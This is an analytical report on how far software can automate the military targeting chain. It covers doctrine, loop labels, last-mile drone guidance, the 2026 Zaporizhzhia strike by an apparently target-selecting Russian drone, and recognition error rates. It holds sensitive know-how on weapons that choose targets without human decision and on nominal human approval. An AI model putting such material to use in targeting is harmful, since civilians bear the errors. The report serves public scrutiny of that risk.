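# Autonomy in precision strike: how much of the targeting chain software can perform before the human role becomes nominal

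## What are the steps of a precision strike, and where do people decide?

A precision strike is an attack with a guided weapon on one particular object or person. Most of the work comes before anyone fires. Somebody has to notice the object, work out what it is, keep it in view, decide that an attack is lawful and worthwhile, and pick a weapon. Afterwards somebody has to find out what the weapon hit. The US armed forces divide this work into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), called the targeting chain, or "kill chain" in military slang.

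Software can now do part of every step. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that appears in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The final human decision, usually offered as reassurance, gives a person control only to the extent that the earlier steps have left something to decide.

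### A truck on a road

Suppose a surveillance drone films a covered truck leaving a farm. The enemy has been firing rockets from the area for a week, and the commander has made launchers and their supply trucks a high priority. A village with a clinic is two kilometres down the road. The truck is invented, but the procedure comes from US doctrine, as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before its May 2026 revision.

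How long people have to think depends on when the truck appeared. Deliberate targeting handles targets known early enough to plan for. The Air Force usually spends 72 to 96 hours preparing an air tasking order, the schedule of air missions for a single day, and has about five orders in progress at once. By the time a planned mission takes off, commanders have approved the target, and the crew normally has authority to engage. Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late for the order, and may have to go from detection to attack in minutes. According to the Air Force, the two differ only in timing, and it is a mistake to assume that deliberate targets are fixed and dynamic ones mobile. A truck that parks in the same yard every night can go into next week's order, but this one was new, so it is a dynamic target.

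In the **find** step, analysts decide whether a detection deserves a closer look. They compare the truck with criteria the commander's staff set in advance. They can nominate it as a potential target, pass it to planners for a later day, keep watching, or drop it. If it turns out to belong to the clinic, they can also add it to the no-strike list.

In the **fix** step, the staff turn sensors on the truck to establish exactly where it is, how long it will stay exposed and, above all, what it is. Positive identification must be based on observed characteristics of the target, whether seen on video or detected as an electronic signature. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of knowledge that contribute to it: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what its operators intend to do. The staff may know one of these without the others.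 A camera may show within seconds that the truck is of a military type but never show whether it carries rockets. Without positive identification, the strike stops. Italy's reservation to the alliance doctrine in NATO (2016) allows identification to wait until the mission is under way only in dynamic targeting, and then places it in the fix step.

**Track.** This step is mostly sustained work rather than decision-making. Sensor operators have to keep the truck in view until the attack is over. If it drives under trees and a similar truck comes out the other side, the staff can't be sure it is the one they identified, and they must repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step too. A commander who needs the drone elsewhere can also end the strike at this point without judging whether the truck is a valid target.

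**Target.** This confusingly named step is often the longest and involves most of the judgement. The operations staff validate the truck as a target, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* summarises a 2016 manual under which an entity, even a hostile one, is a valid target only if its function bears on the commander's objectives and attacking it complies with the law of war.

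The staff then check the no-strike list, a register of protected places and things such as clinics, schools and embassies. An attack on a truck near the clinic is still possible, but the clinic's entry requires the staff to work out what would happen to the clinic. A listed object can also lose its protection. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since superseded, a school that stored weapons could become a lawful target once the regional commander or a delegate approved the change. Some entries are based on policy rather than law, as one member state pointed out in a reservation to the NATO doctrine, so attacking a listed object is not always illegal. Nor is an object automatically a lawful target because it is missing from the list.

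The collateral damage estimate is a rough calculation, made before an attack, of the harm it would do to civilians and civilian property. It may lead the staff to change the plan rather than cancel the attack, for example by letting the truck pass the village and striking it on open road. If the expected casualties exceed a cut-off set for the operation, the decision normally moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders not to treat the figures as "ground truth". Their instruction allows imagery up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, so an estimate can miss recent changes such as a new street market.

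Three legal tests apply throughout:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and at people who are fighting, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions** oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target proves unlawful.

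Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* treats distinction and proportionality as two separate decisions, one about the truck and one about everybody near it. Neither reduces to a figure that a program could look up. The casualty cut-off is a figure, but it settles who must approve the strike, not what counts as excessive. Doubt is harder still. For the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the real difficulty is to say when uncertainty about a target's status makes an attack on it unlawful. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, must be available to advise on all this, but the commander decides. (Legal review of a strike is separate from the legal review of a new weapon, which happens once, before the weapon enters service.)

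The chief of the operations floor at the air headquarters might approve the strike on the truck. The Air Force recommends giving this authority to whichever command post has the best information.

**Engage.** The crew must receive and understand the order, and confirm that the truck is hostile. Identification continues during the attack. If the truck pulls up beside the clinic, or people in civilian clothes climb out of the back, the crew or their controllers can still hold fire.

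**Assess.** Analysts examine what the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. The Joint Chiefs generally discourage recommending a second attack based on that first look, though a confirmed miss can justify one. This step comes too late to stop the strike, but a close examination may show that the truck was carrying furniture.

An armed drone can find, fix, track and attack the truck and then film the result, so one crew and one supervisor may make every decision described above within a few minutes. The six steps therefore do not guarantee six separate checks. The Joint Chiefs accept that coordination and approval may be much shorter in such cases. The Air Force says that moving faster means less planning, sometimes a weapon poorly suited to the job, and a higher risk of collateral damage.

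### Weapon categories and loop labels

Public debate about autonomy mostly concerns the engage step, as does the best-known US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype designed so that a person can halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

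Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include supervised systems defending bases and ships against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Their software may still detect, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to select. The Department of Defense also excludes systems that are not weapon systems from the directive. On a plain reading, that leaves out decision-support systems such as the Pentagon's Maven, the best known, which find, rank or recommend targets for a person to approve.

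A second set of terms describes the person's role instead of the weapon. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can stop an attack but need not approve it, and a human out of the loop does neither. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, but shows that the match is loose. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The same hardware can fit either term, depending on the rules its users adopt.

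A deeper problem with the labels is that all three can apply to a single strike. In the truck example, an officer approved the attack, so a human was in the loop, and a press release would describe the strike that way. But suppose that software kept the camera on the truck while an operator stood ready to correct it. For tracking, the human was on the loop. Suppose also that software had scanned the traffic on forty roads that afternoon and shown the analysts three vehicles. Nobody reviewed the vehicles it discarded, so the human was out of the loop for that part of the find step.

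### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

The human factors paper *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to its own degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation rather than one.

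For choosing, they used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts first and at most reports afterwards. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to level 5 and below, "on the loop" to level 6, and "out of the loop" to level 7 and above. The loop labels therefore describe only one of the four scales, and only roughly.

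Software can also automate information gathering to different degrees. It can highlight the truck on a screen full of traffic, leaving the other vehicles visible for an analyst to compare, or it can filter them out. The table lists tools that could plausibly be used in the truck strike, including automatic target recognition (software that assigns objects in sensor data to classes such as "tank" or "truck") and last-mile autonomy (software that steers a weapon through the final seconds to a target a person has chosen).

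| Function | What software does in the truck strike | Degree of automation | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Scans the roads and shows only vehicles that fit the commander's priorities | High | Set the priorities; never see the discarded vehicles |
| Analysing it | Classes the truck as a rocket supply vehicle; calculates the collateral damage estimate | High | Check the identification against the video, if time allows |
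| Choosing | Puts the truck at the top of a list and proposes a weapon | Medium (level 5) | Approve or reject, with legal advice |
| Acting | Steers the weapon through its final seconds | High after launch | Order the launch; perhaps call it off |

The officer in the third row has real authority to refuse a strike, but the grounds for refusing come from the two rows above. If the software has mistaken a furniture truck for a rocket truck, the collateral damage estimate will still be correct for the road, the no-strike list will show no conflict, and the lawyer will give advice on the assumption that the truck is a military supply vehicle. Only a person who rechecks the video has a chance of catching the error, and the video may not show it.

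Whether people do look again depends partly on psychology. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants. Either could affect an officer facing a list of nominations, which are proposals to treat particular objects or people as targets. The Joint Chiefs had automation bias in mind in 2018, when they urged commanders to automate the steps of targeting where possible but warned in the same appendix against relying on automation for expertise.

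David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The truck strike looks like support by that test, since nothing flew until an officer approved. But it would look the same if the officer approved every truck the software proposed, right or wrong. Such approval is nominal review, which the rules require but which hardly changes which targets the force strikes. A person may give the final approval after software has settled every earlier step, so the question is how much of the chain software can take over before that approval stops making a difference.

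## What can a weapon do by itself after launch?

Launch is the last point at which a person is certain to have any influence over the weapon. After that, software may steer it to a location, keep it on an object that a person has already selected, or select the object. Only the third ability takes the choice of target away from people, and it can run on the same aircraft as the other two.

### Finding the way

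Many guided weapons work out their position from satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location, and the weapon's receiver calculates its own position from how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them and produce a false position (spoofing).

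Inertial guidance needs no outside signal. Onboard instruments measure the weapon's accelerations and turns, and a computer uses them to calculate its position from a known starting point. Measurement errors accumulate during the flight. If an instrument reads acceleration too high by a constant amount e, the calculated position is wrong by about ½et² after a time t. With an error of 0.001 m/s², the weapon is less than 2 metres off after one minute but 180 metres off after ten. Inertial guidance is therefore good for short flights and for brief periods when other guidance is unavailable, but it needs occasional correction on longer flights.

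A weapon can make that correction by comparing the ground below with stored images or height maps of its route. When its sensor readings match the stored data, it adjusts its position. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, and cheap drones can now do it too. According to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), experts who opened the computer of a small Russian attack drone found terrain images that could have kept it on course. The method works poorly where the ground has few landmarks or no longer resembles the stored data, such as over open water, fresh snow or a street flattened by shelling.

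A person who uses any of these methods decides where the weapon will go and normally what it will hit there. Without a radio link, they can't change either after launch. A missile that flies 400 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour arrives half an hour after launch and strikes whatever is at the coordinates, even if a bus has since parked there. The person no longer controls the circumstances of the attack, but they did choose the target. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates with AI, Outlook India (2026) reports.

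Jamming also disrupts a second signal, the radio link between drone and pilot, which is usually the more important one for small drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, so the link has to carry pictures back and commands forward. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes portable Russian jammers that protect a zone of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object. The link therefore tends to fail during the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. Software on board can then take over the steering because it doesn't depend on the link.

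Jamming makes on-board software valuable, but it doesn't by itself force an army to give up human control, because armies have other ways to counter it. Russia was the first to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, on a large scale, and in 2025 it began using networks of drones that relay one another's signals, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A cable keeps a pilot in control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both Russia and Ukraine turned to fibre-optic drones after having trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. Jamming can also become less effective. Militarnyi's *Researchers: Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate* (2026) says that Russian guided bombs grew much more accurate during the year despite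 Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers credit satellite-related upgrades.

### Holding a target that a person has chosen

Last-mile autonomy is the most common answer to the failing link. The operator flies the drone to within sight of the target, marks the target on screen and lets go of the controls. Software then steers towards the target by finding the marked patch of the picture in each new frame, which doesn't require it to recognise the patch as a tank. Some infantry anti-tank missiles have worked in a similar way since the 1990s.

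By then a person has identified the object and approved the attack, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the US policy.

The operator hands the last few seconds of flight to the software. Ukraine's deputy digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, told a forum covered by the defence publisher Janes that Ukrainian operators typically mark the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jamming tends to operate. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a child to walk out of a doorway. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the software, but an override has to travel over the same radio link that the enemy is jamming, so whether a human is on the loop during those 18 seconds may depend on the enemy's jamming equipment.

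The software can also lose its lock on the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, a lawful target that a person had chosen, but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show anyone being hurt, but the same failure could send a drone into a car.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, September 2026) reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gives no absolute numbers, so the figure does not show how widely AI guidance is used. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that successful Ukrainian drone strikes of every kind nearly doubled, from 105,800 in January to 200,218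 in June. If the total stayed near its June level until September, the AI-guided share grew about fivefold.

The same totals show that there can't have been many more than 20,000 AI-guided strikes in January, about 19% of the total, because ten times as many would exceed all the strikes in a month. The true number could be far lower, since a share that rose from 0.2% to 1% would fit the announcement equally well. CSIS gives one reason to suspect that the number was low. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly 2 million drones that year, or about one in 200.

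An army that flies ten times as many guided drones will report about ten times as many hits even if the software does not improve the hit rate. A tenfold rise in successful strikes therefore does not mean that the guidance works better than a pilot.

The ministry's test is more informative. Seven manufacturers took part in the test, which the ministry ran with Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

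Requiring two hits in three attempts is a lenient standard. If each attempt has an independent chance p of hitting, a team passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. A team whose drone hits half the time therefore passes half the time. If the drone hits three times out of four, the team passes 84% of the time, so one would expect about six of seven such teams to pass, and six did. But if every drone hit only 60% of the time, six or more teams would still pass in nearly a quarter of such tests. The result is consistent with decent guidance but does not establish a hit rate. The ministry also did not mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic in its description, and those are the conditions that matter at the front.

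Most published figures come from manufacturers, whose numbers are higher and more precise. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on module called TFL-1 that steers a drone through its last 500 metres. The company says the module makes missions two to five times as successful and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of the drone, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. In April 2026 the company and a partner made a slightly more modest claim, advertising a new drone with the module as two to four times more effective, according to Smith (2026), *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* repeats a claim of ten hits in ten launches from early trials, but a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would achieve that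 about once in every twenty sets of ten launches.

In interviews with CSIS, manufacturers and Ukrainian officers put drones' success rate at 10% to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70% to 80% with it. The manufacturers have an interest in these figures. Success means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, so the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak spot. The figures date from about 2024, and both the jammers and the software have changed since.

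Multipliers like "two to five times" depend heavily on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise be flying. The same interviews put typical FPV missions at 10% to 15% success and highly skilled pilots at 30% to 50%. Reaching 75% is a fivefold gain from 15%, but a gain of only half from 50%. Last-mile guidance probably helps a great deal, and helps novices most. For an army short of trained pilots, the benefit to novices may matter more than any average, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

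### Choosing a target

Last-mile autonomy still needs a pilot to find the target and stay connected until the weapon locks on. Pilots are scarce and in danger. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one FPV drone. A weapon that finds its own target needs none of these people after launch, and it sends no signal that would reveal their location.

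Such a weapon carries a target profile, which describes what to attack in terms its sensors can measure, such as heat, shape, movement or a radio signal. It searches an area and attacks something that fits the profile. People choose the profile, the area and the time of launch. According to the ICRC, as summarised by Hindustan Times, they don't choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. If the weapon has no communications link, they can't find out in time to stop it. Later sections cover how much the choice of area and duration can make up for this, and how reliable the recognition software is.

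None of this requires modern AI. Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s, is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area for hours, searches for air-defence radar emissions, and dives onto a radar when it detects a matching signal. Crews have usually detected a radar before they fire an ordinary anti-radar missile at it, but operators can launch Harpy before anyone knows whether a radar is there. Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the US definition and has been on the market for decades.

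Harpy attracts less alarm than newer drones mainly because it targets signals that match an air-defence radar. Few civilian objects emit such signals, so the weapon is unlikely to mistake a school for a radar. But a match only partly settles the question of distinction, and it gives no information about the radar's surroundings. Harpy will still dive at a radar parked beside a hospital, and anyone who judged whether the strike was proportionate will have done so without knowing the hospital would be involved.

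A weapon with a camera can select targets by their recognisable appearance, including vehicles and people, rather than only by their emissions. Many readers first learned of this possibility from a case that is still disputed. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, when forces of the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made quadcopter with an explosive charge, had hunted down and attacked convoys during the retreat. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

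The panel's report described how the weapons were programmed. It did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and its sentence about the convoys also covered ordinary remotely piloted drones. News reports went further, soon describing the events in Libya as the first time a robot had decided to kill a person. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target without an operator's command. A drone that attacks without a data connection might be choosing its own target or attacking one that a person had marked before the connection ended. Outsiders can't tell which without the software or a record of the flight, and in Libya they had neither.

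By 2026 there was much better evidence of weapons that choose their own targets, and it came from both sides of the war in Ukraine. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said Ukraine could send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The Ukrainian news report *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* cites Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July, as saying that Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said it attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians.

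That is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's assurance in September that a human still makes the decision to strike. The most charitable reading is that the assurance covers the guidance modules in the ministry's test but not the Crimean experiments. Or the ministry may count the decision to launch as the decision to strike, in which case the assurance would be true of almost any weapon, including Harpy.

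*Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. This is compatible with Fedorov and Brown because the think tank uses a demanding definition, under which the drone should plan its own route, navigate, find the target and work out how to strike it. A weapon that can't do all of this can still meet the US definition, which requires only that it select and engage a target.

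### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. They were Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type. On 24 August, *The New York Times* published an investigation of the attack. The details here come from other outlets' reports on that investigation.

Russian operators chose a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and launched the drones at it, with no radio link to them after launch. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks, according to Hindustan Times. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Three of them died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, according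 to Outlook India.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. This is hard to verify because the drone explodes and the Russian government has confirmed nothing. Meduza lists the evidence that Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators relied on, some of which is stronger than the rest.

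The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group was transmitting, so it is very unlikely that a pilot was steering them. This does not show that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates. The terrain images in the computer do not show it either, because they are used for navigation.

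The main evidence that the drone does more than fly to coordinates is its program code. Ukrainian officials said that the minicomputer, a consumer product made by Nvidia, was not encrypted, so specialists could read what the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, which they said included propane tanks.

The evidence still has gaps. *The New York Times* photographed the computers of two drones that had failed to explode, and *Rzeczpospolita* says these came from earlier attacks. *Meduza* notes that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials said they had read the computer of the drone that struck the city, but they belong to one side in the war. Because the drone missed, nobody can infer its target from the point of impact. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, called this the first documented case of its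 kind, though *Rzeczpospolita* reports that she said this would be true only if the findings hold up.

Earlier evidence makes the Ukrainian account more credible. According to Meduza, Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna before the strike, so the design was known before there were any deaths to explain. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya of this kind and said he had previously seen the arrangement only on another Russian drone, the V2U. There is strong evidence that no pilot was flying the drone and that Russia was using Molniyas trained to pick out objects. The claim that this drone selected the propane tanks in its last seconds is a reasonable inference from that evidence.

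Even if the account is right in every detail, how much the software decided is debatable. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station. If the station was the target, people selected it and the software chose only where on the site to strike, which is fairly close to last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times says the drone was sent to an area without a designated target. If the target was a fuel tank or pump, the software selected it. The second description fits the ICRC's definition better, because the operators could not know which object the drone would attack. But they had narrowed the choice to one small site, while a Harpy's operators may let it search a whole region.

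The choice of target also had less to do with the deaths than readers might assume from the headlines. The drone failed to reach whatever it was aiming at; it did not mistake an apartment building for a propane tank. Last-mile software might have flown it into the same wall even if a pilot had marked the tank before losing the link. People also decided to send explosives to a petrol station next to housing. Full autonomy removed the chance of a late correction. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, or seen the people beside it and turned away, if the pilot wanted to spare them.

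### The same drone on either side of the line

According to Hindustan Times, a drone that tracks a target and a drone that chooses one can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. *Defining Autonomy* calls the US definition functional rather than physical because it depends on what the human does, not on the weapon's hardware.

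A weapon that detects and tracks targets can also easily be changed to attack them by itself. CSIS interviewed the Ukrainian company ZIR, whose add-on module already detects and classifies vehicles so that a drone can lock onto them. ZIR was working towards a drone that would find and attack targets in a set zone by itself. DevDroid, another Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it leaves out automatic firing for fear of hitting Ukrainian soldiers. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* quotes one of its staff as saying "We can enable it," and adding that the company first needed more experience to know when it would be safe. Enabling it would not change the gun's appearance.

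A weapon's software can change during flight. The YFQ-44A, a prototype uncrewed jet that Anduril is building for the US Air Force, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air, according to Hindustan Times. Both programs may well keep a human in charge of firing, but an inspector who examined the jet on the runway would learn little about which program would be running an hour later.

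This is a problem for any rule that allows last-mile autonomy but bans weapons that choose their own targets. Arms control has usually worked best with things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos and bombers. To enforce this rule, inspectors would have to read the code on a very large number of cheap aircraft, and read it again after every update. Armies have good reasons to refuse such inspections. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its on-board software because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, and readable code would let the enemy copy the software too. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could read the Russian module only because somebody had left it unencrypted.

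Even readable code shows only what a weapon can do. If a drone has one mode in which the operator marks the target and another in which the software picks it, an investigator who recovers the computer will find the same program whichever mode the operator used. To establish what happened on a given flight, the investigator would need a record of who marked which object and when, and the explosion normally destroys any copy on board.

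Any remaining copy is held by the army that launched the drone. To prove that it followed the rule, a government could log every target its operators marked and let outsiders check the logs against the strikes, but in a war this would give them a detailed record of its operations. A government accused of breaking the rule could say, as STM did about the Kargu-2, that an operator gave the command, and outsiders would usually be unable to disprove it.

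## How reliably can software recognise a lawful target?

Drones that pick their own targets depend on automatic target recognition, as do headquarters programs that propose targets for an officer to approve. Good software can identify vehicles correctly more than 90% of the time in images much like its training data, but the rate can drop below 25% in a new setting. Correctly identifying a vehicle also doesn't establish that attacking it is lawful.

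### A class and a score

Recognition software first finds the parts of an image that may contain an object of interest, then assigns each object to a class, such as "tank". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, calls these stages detection and classification. The software also gives each object a score, usually between 0 and 1, which reflects how well it matches the training examples of that class. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* gives the example of a system that identifies a missile by how closely it matches other objects labelled "missile".

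Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score below which the program ignores an object. With a low threshold the program finds nearly all the tanks but also flags many tractors, while with a high one it flags few tractors but misses tanks that are half hidden or badly lit. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better software or better images.

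The right confidence threshold depends on the harm each kind of error could do. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used a program to outline military vehicles in photographs and kept outlines that scored above 0.35. A wrong outline did little harm because they inspected the pictures afterwards. Soldiers use thresholds too. A representative of a Ukrainian drone company told Business Insider that it is better to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away. Ukrainian troops destroy some of their own drones this way, but missing an enemy drone could kill them. By contrast, when a force attacks vehicles on a public road, false alarms may kill civilians.

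### A hundred military vehicles among ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a district's roads in one day, and 100 of them are military. The software flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones as military. That gives 95 correct flags and 198 wrong ones (2% of 9,900), so only 32% of the flags are correct.

In general, if a share p of the vehicles is military, the software detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is

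pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 2% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

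In the first row, a given flag has a 68% chance of being wrong, even though the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets flagged, is only 2%. Engineers call this chance the false discovery rate, and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports it alongside the share of targets that the software misses. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, while the software in the first row is right about 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles, or 97.97%.

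Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of correct flags to about 91%, but an army can't normally get this result just by raising the threshold. A higher threshold also lowers the detection rate, perhaps to the 60% in the third row, where the software misses 40 military vehicles.

The last row uses the same software as the first, but on roads where half the traffic is military. This is why some people in the US military are more willing to rely on recognition software at sea. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses their argument that once civilian ships have had time to leave a war zone, nearly everything the software detects there should be hostile, so planners could tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a city. The argument is sound only if the civilians have left. A fishing boat whose crew missed the warning is just as likely to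 trigger a false alarm as before, and the people reading the flag have more reason to believe it.

A second sensor can remove most of the wrong flags if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would keep about 90 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones from the 293 flagged in the first row, so 96% of the remaining flags would be right. But a civilian truck that looks military to one camera will probably look military to another, and if both sensors make the same mistakes, all 198 wrong flags remain.

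### Snow, camouflage and unfamiliar ground

The best-known accuracy figures are now out of date. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* put an early Maven algorithm's accuracy at about 80% for people, vehicles and building types, a week into its first combat trials. In 2024 Bloomberg reported, and the Kyiv Independent repeated, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with closer to 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and US staff had the algorithms retrained overnight.

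Later retraining has probably made the 2024 figures for Maven obsolete. They also omit the false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate from them how many of the objects Maven labelled as tanks were something else.

A public test from November 2026 helps explain why accuracy collapses. It used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. For more than 25 years researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles, and the best programs now score about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The training and test images share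 the same surroundings, so a network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

Shaya then used a newer set of images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. The network was trained on images of two simple scenes and scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes. On images from a factory area, a city and woodland, it scored 22.8%. Cropping the images to a square around the vehicle raised the score to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better on the new scenes.

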